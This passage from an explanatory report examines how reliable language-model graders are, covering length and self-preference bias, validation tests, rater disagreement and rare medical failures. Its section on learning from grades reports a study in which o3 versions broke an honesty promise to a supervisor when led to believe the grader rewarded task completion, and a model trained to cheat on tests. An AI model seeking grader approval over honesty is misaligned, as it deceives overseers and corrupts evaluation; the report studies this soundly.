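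Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, got a different result by expanding answers to about 2.8 times their length in a way that should have led an unbiased grader to call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter version. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.0025 in Norman and colleagues' study. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways that can outweigh length, whereas Soumik's pairs were meant to differ in little else. Length may therefore have little effect on most comparisons but still decide close ones.

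Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik gave five graders the same content as plain prose and with markdown, the code for headings and bullet points. Four strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the formatting 57% of the time on average, while the same four graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample was small, and the graders date from 2024 and 2025. An evaluator could strip the formatting before grading, but would then give no credit for a layout that helps the reader.

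### Models that grade their own answers

A grader may also favour its own answers. One explanation is that graders give higher marks than people do to text that is predictable to them, and a model's own writing is very predictable to it. This could happen even when the grader doesn't recognise the text as its own.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. The researchers measured bias by subtracting the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fourth on average, the bias was two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places.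 Because the measure compares rankings of the same answers, answer quality alone doesn't explain this result.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the self-preference in earlier studies came from the grader's uncertainty. The researchers took questions where the grader's own answer was the worse of two, replaced that answer with an equally bad one by another model, and measured how often the grader still voted for the worse answer. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers 39% of the time, only 7 percentage points more than for other models' inferior answers. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured.

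This is a strong objection to the older results, but it doesn't explain Ansari and colleagues' finding well. A grader that was merely unsure would tend to place its own answer nearer the middle, which would push the best models' answers down. But every model moved its own answers up.

A more plausible explanation for self-preference is that the same beliefs shape a model's answers and its grades. A model that treats a certain drug as the right choice will recommend it, then approve of answers that do the same. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-5 correctly judged whether code passed a test 97% of the time, but was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. The misunderstanding that caused a bug may also have led GPT-5 to miss it. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, self-preference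 shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could change the ranking of the leading models.

Hiding the author's name is easy and helps with a separate problem, the bias caused by authorship labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models grade selections instead of written text, which removed most clues from style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its mark, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. But hiding names cannot stop a grader from sharing the beliefs of the model it grades, especially when both are the same model.

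### Graders that agree with each other but not with experts

For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare literature reviews on topics they knew. Each expert saw two anonymous drafts and chose the better one on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for future research and overall usefulness. People wrote some of the drafts and nine AI systems wrote the rest. The experts ranked the human drafts first on all five criteria. When they picked a winner between an AI draft and a human one, they judged the AI draft more useful overall only 23% of the time.

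Qwen3-235B then graded 500 of the comparisons. It ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten for overall usefulness. Its rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 for coverage, but only at 0.43 to 0.47 for the other criteria. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the grader can detect fairly well whether a draft cites the expected papers, but has difficulty judging how well the draft brings them together.

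The evidence for this contrast is weak. The correlations are based on only ten ranks, and on individual comparisons the grader agreed with experts slightly less often about coverage (59%) than about research suggestions (62%). Experts agreed with one another 83% of the time about coverage and 56% about suggestions, so the grader did worse on coverage relative to agreement among experts.

The grader's low ranking of human drafts is harder to dismiss. Without those drafts, its overall ranking of the nine AI systems matches the experts' except for two swapped pairs of adjacent systems. The grader would therefore have looked excellent if Zhao and colleagues had validated it on AI drafts alone.

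The grader also ranked the AI systems much better than it judged individual pairs. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, which used one-sentence interpretations of interviews with mathematics teachers. Scores from their grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the broad differences in how people rated five models, but often differed from human ratings on single excerpts, particularly non-literal ones. They recommend using graders to rule out weak models, not to replace human judgment.

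Zhao and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, grade the drafts. As with the ratings of news sites, the models agreed with each other more than with the experts. The two models gave the same verdict on overall usefulness 75% of the time, while Qwen matched the experts 61% of the time. Both models may have preferred the polish of machine-written prose.

Separate marks for each criterion may also give less information than they seem to. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four older graders for marks on five criteria and an overall verdict. Marks for most of the criteria rose and fell almost together, with correlations often above 0.93, as if they mostly reflected one general impression. Yet the marks explained the overall verdicts poorly, leaving 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for a DeepSeek model that didn't reason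 first.

The literature review grader agreed with experts more closely after Zhao and colleagues showed it similar comparisons that experts had already judged, along with research suggestions from human drafts. Its alignment with the experts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for overall usefulness and from 0.43 to 0.84 for research suggestions. Since people wrote all the example suggestions, the grader may partly have learned to prefer human drafts. The examples also pass on the experts' tastes, including any liking for fashionable research topics.

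### Criteria for long outputs

A grader's task is narrower when it only has to decide whether an output meets one criterion. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested model graders on this task with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 such decisions about research reports and the logs of AI agents writing software. The reports average about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the logs about 49,000. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4%, a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81. These two figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so the labels must have been close to evenly split.

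Peng and colleagues scored graders by balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on criteria that were met and its accuracy on criteria that were not. Guessing scores 50%. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7%, and the human annotators scored 94.5% when measured against the final labels. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%. These are good results for long material that few people would want to read.

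These results apply only to criteria with a definite answer, because the researchers had removed any that were ambiguous, depended on preference or lacked the necessary evidence. A criterion such as "mentions the risk of delirium" could have stayed in the set, but "weighs the risk of delirium sensibly" would probably have been removed.

Many of the errors came from graders passing responses that met only part of a requirement. In one example, an agent had secret instructions never to reveal passwords or mention the rule against doing so. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and cited the rule. The grader was supposed to check whether the agent had kept its instructions secret, but it passed the agent for protecting the key. Graders also added requirements that the criterion did not contain.

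A grader's performance also depends on how the evaluator runs it. On the coding logs, every model tested did worse when it had to check four or five criteria at once, often by more than ten points. Stricter instructions raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An evaluator who changes the model or the prompt therefore needs to validate the grader again.

### When a model learns from the grades

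Developers also use graders in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A grader's mistakes are much more harmful in this setting. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task and only 10 are good. A grader passes all 10, but also wrongly passes 5% of the other 990, or about 50. It agrees with an expert on 95% of the attempts, but five out of six attempts it passes are bad. Its kappa, about 0.28, would at least be a warning. Training on these scores makes the bad attempts more common, along with whatever features led the grader to pass them.

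A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend, so the two are hard to tell apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse.

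The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it:

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In 14 coding evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preference for a style of code more often, on average, when it differed from that of the users or developers. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

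These are experimental models with artificial beliefs, and the o3 versions had not had the safety training that might have reduced the effect, so the study doesn't show how often released models behave this way. But it does reveal a problem with validating a grader only once. Agreement between people and a grader on today's answers is weak evidence that they will agree on answers from a model that has since learned what the grader rewards. A developer who trains against a grader needs to keep comparing its marks with those of people who took no part in the training, and to use a different grader for the final benchmark.

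### Testing a grader before relying on it

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, by Dev and colleagues, tests a grader by changing answers whose marks are known. Some changes, such as rewriting an acceptable answer to break the rubric, should reverse the mark. Others, such as paraphrasing, adding blank lines or making the answer longer without new content, shouldn't affect it. The harness also submits the same answer twice to see whether the marks match.

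None of the four graders that Dev and colleagues tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. Layout changes generally reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did, and marks from 1 to 6 on school essays were less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. When the researchers altered 16 logs of AI agents so that they broke a rule, three graders caught 14 of the 16 violations and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Most of the other tests used only about ten cases per benchmark, so a grader that passes seven of ten could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. More cases would narrow that range, but a stress test can find only the weaknesses its designers thought to test, and its results depend on the original marks being correct.

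Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether a grader is a good substitute for a person. Their test needs at least three people to mark the same 50 to 100 items. Suppose three geriatricians have marked 100 answers about surgery. The test leaves out one doctor at a time and checks whether the grader's marks or that doctor's are closer to the marks of the other two. To pass, the grader must do at least as well as most of the doctors, with some allowance for its lower cost. In nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompt. Trying several models and prompts makes a lucky pass more likely, so the evaluator should test the chosen model and prompt again on new items.

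It is often hard to get the same people to mark everything, and *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require it. The test repeatedly draws panels of human marks, replaces one mark with the grader's, and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall too far. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task. Both tests treat people's marks as the standard, so if all three geriatricians overlook the same drug interaction, a grader that also overlooks it will pass more easily than one that notices it.

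Using graders from several makers helps when their mistakes differ. If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs, so a vote should correct many of them. Voting would probably have helped less with the literature reviews. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that a panel from five makers reduced self-preference without removing it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points to evidence that graders also favour models from the same maker, so a panel with two graders from one company may favour that company's models. Asking one grader repeatedly helps less. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit came within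 three to five votes, because more votes can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

Evaluators can save time by asking experts to review only the cases on which model graders disagree. These cases are worth checking because self-preference tends to be worse on criteria on which graders disagree. But this procedure misses the mistakes that graders share. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 verdicts and 5% of those are wrong, 45 errors will go unchecked. If experts also reviewed a random 100 of the agreed verdicts, they would find about five of these errors. That would be enough to alert the evaluator to shared mistakes, though most of the other 40 would remain in the scores.

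## What counts as a good answer when informed people disagree

Checking a grader against people only works if the people agree on a verdict. If half of the geriatricians would operate on the father and half would not, the evaluator has to know why they disagree before deciding which half the grader should match, if either.

### Four reasons to disagree

Two doctors might differ over whether the operation is too risky for any of these reasons:

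| Source of disagreement | How the doctors differ | What a benchmark's makers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | One takes "risky" to mean likely to kill him, the other likely to end his independence | Define the term |
| Missing context | One assumes that his heart is healthy, the other that it isn't | Add the fact, or give credit for asking |
| Different evidence | One relies on a trial in younger patients, the other on her own patients | Give everyone the same studies |
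| Different values | Both expect a one in ten chance of death, but only one thinks it worth taking | State whose values apply, or accept more than one answer |

Better instructions can remove disagreement caused by vagueness or ambiguity. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* uses "vagueness" for concepts with no precise definition, such as "stereotype", and "ambiguity" for instructions that give too little context. Sharing evidence helps less, because two doctors can trust the same trial to different degrees, and sometimes nobody has run the trial that would settle the matter. Rewording the question doesn't remove differences in values, because adding one patient's priorities settles it only for patients who share them.

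Questions in existing benchmarks often lack context. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,580 questions from five widely used benchmarks and classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete. They had language models write follow-up questions with possible answers. For a request for help with a pumpkin pie, the follow-up questions covered how many people it should serve and whether it had to be gluten-free. Agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points among both human and model evaluators when they saw this context. The reasons they gave also referred more to content and less to style, so some had probably been using style to choose between answers when they didn't know what the person needed.

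### What a majority vote discards

Benchmark makers often settle the remaining disagreement by majority vote. Suppose the chatbot tells the daughter, "At 80, your father has to be realistic," and 100 raters decide whether this is insensitive. Fifty-five say no and 45 say yes. The makers store "no" as the correct label, as they would have if all 100 had said no.

On questions like this one, a grader that always sides with the majority scores 100%, while the average human rater scores 55%. The grader has learned only which group is slightly larger, but its score makes it look far better than people at recognising insensitivity. It would agree with a randomly chosen rater only 55% of the time.

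The stored label also depends on which people the benchmark's makers happen to ask. If 55% of the wider population would say no and 45% would say yes, and the makers ask five people at random, there is a 41% chance that most of the five will say yes and the label will contradict the majority view. Even with 101 raters, the chance is about 16%.

It also matters who the 45 are. If most of them have cared for an elderly parent, the people who know most about such conversations have been outvoted. The same will probably happen on similar questions, and the benchmark will leave out the carers' view entirely.

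Recording how raters split, instead of only the majority verdict, avoids some of this. An evaluator can ask the grader what share of raters would say yes and apply the Brier score to each rater's verdict. If 45% of raters say yes, a grader that answers 45% has an average penalty of 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.25, while one that answers 0% has a penalty of 0.45. The grader therefore does best by reporting the actual split. But the split doesn't show how many raters could have given either verdict.

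### Asking for every acceptable label

Here are two groups of 100 people who would produce the same vote:

| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept either | Pick "yes" if they must choose | Accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Group B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

In group B, the 30 people who would accept either label split evenly when they have to choose. If a company wanted to remove any sentence that at least half its readers could reasonably call insensitive, it would keep this one for group A and remove it for group B. The company can't tell from the votes alone which group it has.

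Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the choice of a model grader. They started with 11 existing rating tasks, on qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, for which at least three people had each picked one label per item. They gave the same items to commercial models in two forms, asking for a single label in one and for every label that could reasonably apply in the other. They ran each form ten times per item.

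The models differed a great deal in how they chose between two labels they found reasonable. When GPT-3.5 Turbo picked "not toxic", there was about a 4% chance that it would also have accepted "toxic", compared with 44% for Mistral Small.

Nobody had asked the human raters which other labels they would accept. The researchers therefore estimated how many raters would have accepted each label under a range of assumptions, based on the range they had seen in the models. They then set a threshold, such as counting an item as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. This let them see which model most often made the same decisions as people, and whether that model also scored best on the usual measures of agreement.

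Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models as graders on 11 tasks. Graders chosen by their agreement with single labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by their agreement with sets of acceptable labels. In one example the researchers highlight, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best grader but came fourth when everyone had to pick one label. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, the best grader of toxicity came seventh by that measure.

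The rankings change because a grader and a person can find the same labels reasonable and still pick different ones, which a forced choice counts as a disagreement. A forced choice can also make a grader look good for picking the same label as most people, even when the grader would not have accepted the same alternatives.

The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on assumptions about what people would have accepted. The researchers also assumed that raters were equally willing to accept a second label for every item in a task, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But the problem exists without those assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, single labels reveal the acceptable sets only if the instructions explain what to do when more than one label fits. The easiest fix is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. For an existing dataset, asking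 raters for both a single label and all acceptable labels on roughly 100 items recovers most of the missing information.

Someone still has to choose the threshold, which is also a value judgment. A hospital might remove a sentence that 20% of readers could call insensitive, while a discussion forum might remove it only at 60%. An evaluator who uses sets has to make this choice openly, and a hospital that dislikes the forum's threshold can apply its own to the same ratings.

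### Five models and a thousand claims

A panel of models can't supply the missing answer key either. In a May 2026 comparison, five leading AI systems assessed 1,000 recent claims people had submitted to a fact-checking platform. The systems were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Sonar Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search. Each had to label every claim "true", "mostly true", "misleading" or "false", with no explanation.

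| Verdicts on a claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| All five agreed | 328 |
| One differed from the other four | 224 |
| Three agreed and two differed | 316 |
| No label had a majority | 132 |

The systems disagreed on 67% of the claims. About half of these disagreements were only one step apart, such as "true" against "mostly true". But on 21% of all the claims, at least one system answered "true" and another "false".

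If only one label can be correct for each claim, at least 1,252 of the 5,000 verdicts (25%) must be wrong. This minimum assumes that the most popular label is always correct, which leaves one wrong verdict on each of the 224 claims, two on each of the 316 and at least three on each of the 132.

The comparison can't show which systems were right, because nobody had established the correct labels. A single system could have been right about all 1,000 claims. The majority verdict is a poor substitute for those labels, because if four systems repeat an outdated report and the fifth has found the correction, the only correct answer is outvoted. The five votes also weren't independent, since two came from versions of the same Gemini model, which agreed with each other 75% of the time.

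The systems disagreed partly for the same reasons doctors do. Two of them could search the web, so they had different evidence about recent events from the other three. The labels were also unclear, because a claim can be mostly true and still misleading. Gemini 3 Pro without search answered "true" or "false" 94% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 only 55%. The five systems never all chose "mostly true" for the same claim. Clearer labels would probably remove many of the one-step differences, but would do little about claims that one system labels "true" and another "false".

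### Neutral when answering, decisive when grading

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 900 questions chosen because people disagree on the answer. The questions cover seven kinds of disagreement: moral dilemmas, unclear causes, ambiguous language, unsolved scientific questions, matters of taste, public controversies and social customs. Where the researchers had data on people's answers, they mostly kept questions for which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer.

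The researchers tested five models in three roles. As answerers, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As graders, they read two short answers, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. They either compared the two, choosing the better one or declaring a tie, or scored each separately from 0 to 10. In the third role, two copies of a model debated for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers counted a response as neutral if the model called the question debatable, declared a tie or gave both sides the same score.

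On 100 public controversies from the website ProCon, three of the models were neutral this often:

| Model | Answering | Comparing two answers | Scoring answers separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0% | 32% | 17% |

Neutrality dropped in the same way on matters of taste and unsolved scientific questions, but not on every kind of question. One story asks whether a father caused his son's injury by stopping to help a stranger, because a neighbour then drove the boy home and they were in a crash. On stories like this, GPT-4o's neutrality rose from 22% when it answered the question to 42% when it scored the two answers separately.

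Part of the contrast comes from the set-up. GPT-4o often took a side when asked an open question without "debatable" as an option, so the 94% shows how it answers when reminded that it can be neutral. Picking a winner isn't always partisan either, because the graders had to judge helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and one of two essays on immigration may be better on those criteria. When models scored the essays separately, the gap between the two sides averaged only 1.13 points out of 10.

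Changing the debaters hardly affected how often a judge declared a tie, which is a stronger sign of a built-in habit. This shows a steady tendency to pick winners, though not that a judge always picks the same side. Radharapu and colleagues do describe some apparent leanings. The models tended to favour saving more lives in moral dilemmas, and to answer "no" where scientific results were mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections.

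All five models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a model that writes fairly about both sides may not grade them fairly. *MoReBench* used a better test of a grader's fairness when it gave the grader strong arguments for opposite conclusions and compared the scores.

### Matching the spread of opinion

Counting neutral responses assumes that neutrality is what a good answer needs. People who build these tests have at least four different standards in mind, and each would ask for a different reply to the daughter:

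| Standard | What the chatbot would do |
|---|---|
| Match the spread of opinion | Recommend surgery as often as doctors would |
| Present each side fairly | Give her the best case for surgery and the best case against |
| Reason to a stated view | Recommend one option, with reasons she can challenge |
| Adapt to the asker | Find out what her father wants and advise accordingly |

Matching the spread of opinion makes the most sense when a model stands in for a group. If a hospital wants to know how patients would react to a letter, a model that gives only the most common reaction is misleading. The same goes for a model that replaces a panel of raters.

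Radharapu and colleagues compared graders' answers with people's on moral, causal and linguistic questions. They counted a win for one side as 1 and a tie as 0.5, and averaged over three rounds. They then measured the distance between the grader's split and the human split with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A grader that picks "yes" every time, for example, has a split of 100 to 0, which is far from a human split of 60 to 40. More decisive graders tended to be further from people's answers.

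Matching the spread of opinion can be a bad standard for advice. If 55% of doctors favour surgery, a chatbot could match them perfectly by recommending it to 55 of every 100 families, chosen at random. Each family would get a confident answer that didn't depend on their father's condition. On factual questions, matching opinion also means reproducing popular mistakes.

### Presenting each side fairly

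A balanced answer leaves the decision to the person who has to live with the consequences. It also limits the influence of a chatbot that gives the same advice to millions of people. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that no canonical standard exists for the best answer to a disputed question, but argues that a good answer should acknowledge the dispute and cover a range of perspectives.

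They collected 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality. For each, they retrieved documents from websites they considered trustworthy, had GPT-4 extract the perspectives and write an explanation of each, and had three people check the results. To score an answer, a small language model reads it and then calculates how surprising each stored perspective is. The measure of surprise is perplexity, which is 10 if the model gives each word a typical probability of 1 in 10, and 30 if the typical probability is 1 in 30. The score is the total over all the perspectives:

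score = Σ perplexity(perspective<sub>i</sub>, given the answer)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a question has two perspectives. An answer that explains both might score 10 + 10 = 20, while one that explains only the first might score 10 + 30 = 40, because the second perspective is still surprising.

On 100 questions, this simple measure's rankings of five models' answers had a correlation of 0.825 with people's rankings, compared with 0.706 for a method that used GPT-4o as a grader. The 12 models that Xu and colleagues tested usually recognised that a question was disputed, but varied much more in how many perspectives they covered.

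However, coverage isn't the same as fairness. In the paper's example, one perspective on how crop circles form is that extraterrestrials made them. The formula gives this perspective as much weight as any other, so an answer that sensibly leaves it out would get a worse score. When people disagree about evidence, a good answer has to make clear how strong the evidence is on each side. Radharapu and colleagues add that developers don't always want neutrality. For example, drinking alcohol is legal in some countries and not in others, but someone in a particular country needs to know the law there.

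Two AI companies have published tests of political fairness. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test with about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five political framings, and checks the answers for five kinds of bias. OpenAI designed the test to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but left out answers that use web search.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* uses pairs of prompts. A pair might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of stricter gun laws and an equally persuasive one against them. A model that writes a passionate essay for one side and a hesitant one for the other is not being even-handed, even if neither contains a false statement. The prompts cover a range of topics and common chatbot tasks.

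Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the models tested, which could have favoured it, although two competitors still scored higher. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check with GPT-5 as a second grader on 250 prompts. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Adding more graders won't settle whether such a pair is even-handed, because that depends on how the standard defines even-handedness.

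Both companies also use their definitions of fairness to train their own models, so a high score partly shows that the training worked. Equal treatment is the wrong goal when the evidence strongly favors one side. If one prompt asks for proof that vaccines cause autism and the other asks for proof that they don't, a model should not write equally convincing essays for both.

### Taking a view, and fitting it to the asker

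Someone who asks a trusted doctor for advice often wants to know what the doctor would do. If a daughter asks about her father's operation, a list of considerations on both sides can leave her no closer to a decision. A recommendation with reasons gives her something to question, and she may learn more from finding that she disagrees with it. Cooper and colleagues' method is the most developed way to test such answers. It rates arguments instead of conclusions, so a model can do well whichever view it defends. But the ratings don't measure whether the model should have offered a view at all. It probably should in the daughter's case, if she asks for one. On abortion, many people would prefer that a widely used chatbot not give its opinion, however well it argues.

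Adapting the answer to the person asking is the most attractive standard when people disagree because they lack context. Doctors who disagree about how to treat frail 80-year-olds in general might quickly agree about one who dreads a nursing home more than an early death.

Malaviya and colleagues measured how well models adapt to the person asking. On 1,881 questions, people and model graders compared answers from three pairs of models under different conditions. When both the models and the evaluators saw the same details about the asker, the ranking of two models could reverse. So the model that writes the better general answer doesn't always give the better answer when it knows who is asking.

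In another condition, the models answered without any details, and only the evaluators knew who was asking. The default answers best suited Western, high-income, young or middle-aged people with a basic knowledge of the subject. An 80-year-old who asked about his own operation might therefore get a less suitable answer unless he mentioned his age. Language models invented the details in these tests, and those details may not reflect what real people would say about themselves, although human checkers judged 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

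Adaptation can also turn into flattery. As Xu and colleagues note, some people ask a question only to hear that they are right, and a model that adapts to their opinions will tell them so. An evaluator could test for this by changing one detail at a time. If the daughter adds that her father has heart failure, the estimated risk of surgery should go up. If she adds that she has already decided against surgery, the advice might become gentler, but the estimated risk should stay the same.

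## Whether an average score can support a high-stakes decision

Suppose the father's hospital wants to offer patients' families a chatbot and has to choose between two models. Each has answered the same 1,000 medical questions, and doctors have sorted the mistakes by how much harm they could do:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 960 | 930 |
| Mild mistakes | 20 | 60 |
| Moderate mistakes | 8 | 8 |
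| Severe mistakes | 12 | 2 |

Model A has the higher average, 96% against 93%. But an average treats all mistakes alike, so forgetting to mention a follow-up appointment costs as much as recommending a drug that could kill the patient. The hospital needs to weigh each kind of mistake by its harm:

expected harm = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*h*<sub>k</sub>

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers with a mistake of severity *k*, and *h*<sub>k</sub> is the harm one such mistake does. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scores medical advice this way, giving more severe errors more weight. Suppose the hospital counts a mild mistake as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. Model A's harm per 1,000 answers is then 20 × 1 + 8 × 8 + 12 × 24 = 372, and model B's is 60 × 1 + 8 × 8 + 2 × 24 = 172, so model A does more than twice as much harm despite its higher average.

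Someone has to choose the weights, and no experiment can show how many missed appointments are as bad as one death. But sometimes the conclusion is the same under many different weights. In this example, model A does more harm on any scale where a severe mistake counts more than four times as much as a mild one. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests for dangerous omissions, uses weights from 1 to 4 depending on how urgent the situation is, and several of its main findings held with or without the weights.

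### Harm in real medical cases

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take across these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could do severe harm, a 1 means that taking it could, and the middle of the scale is for uncertain cases. The model being tested writes a plan for each patient, and a model grader matches the plan to the list. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it as severe.

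In tests that ran until June 2026, systems gave advice that could have done severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Some of these would not have misled a careful doctor, because the grader often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it but didn't state it. Otherwise, the grader agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with one another.

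A harm rate from one set of questions may not apply to another. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of model graders flagged 13.4% of one model's answers to MedQA, a set of exam-style patient cases, as critically harmful. It flagged only 2.9% of the same model's answers to PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The graders also judged harm differently, with one scoring social harm at about twice the panel's average. The hospital would therefore need to test the model on questions like those its patients' families ask, and have a person check what the graders count as harmful.

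### How many trials a rare failure needs

Severe failures may be so rare that a test of ordinary size contains none. If a model fails on each question with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent questions without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

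*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 questions and no failures, the true rate could still be about 1%. If families asked the chatbot 100,000 questions a year, it could give 1,000 dangerous answers despite a perfect test. Ruling out lower rates takes far more questions, and more still if the model fails once:

| Failure rate to rule out | Questions needed with no failures | Questions needed with one failure |
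|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Comparing two models is even harder. If one fails on 0.1% of questions and the other on 0.2%, each needs to answer about 23,500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Medical benchmarks are much smaller than this. A system that made no severe errors on Wu and colleagues' 100 cases could still make them in 3% of similar cases. The benchmark also has 1,000 variants of these cases, which test whether changing irrelevant details affects a model's advice. The variants provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent cases would, because a model that gets a fact about a drug wrong in one case will probably repeat the mistake in every variant of that case.

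An evaluator can use questions more efficiently by concentrating on dangerous situations. If one question in 100 concerns an emergency, a random set of 300 will contain about three. If the evaluator instead tests 300 emergencies and finds no failures, that puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate in emergencies, and so of about 0.01% on what emergencies contribute to the overall failure rate. This works only for dangers that someone has thought to include.

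The formula also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.25% after 300 clean verdicts. False alarms are less of a problem. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would produce about 300 false alarms in a test of 30,000. Doctors could check those in 50 hours at ten minutes each, whereas reading all 30,000 answers would take them 5,000 hours. These numbers support Wu and colleagues, who argue that expert review of a sample can't systematically detect rare but severe failures. High-stakes decisions therefore have the greatest need for automated grading, even though people trust it least for them.

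### HealthBench and the worst of several answers

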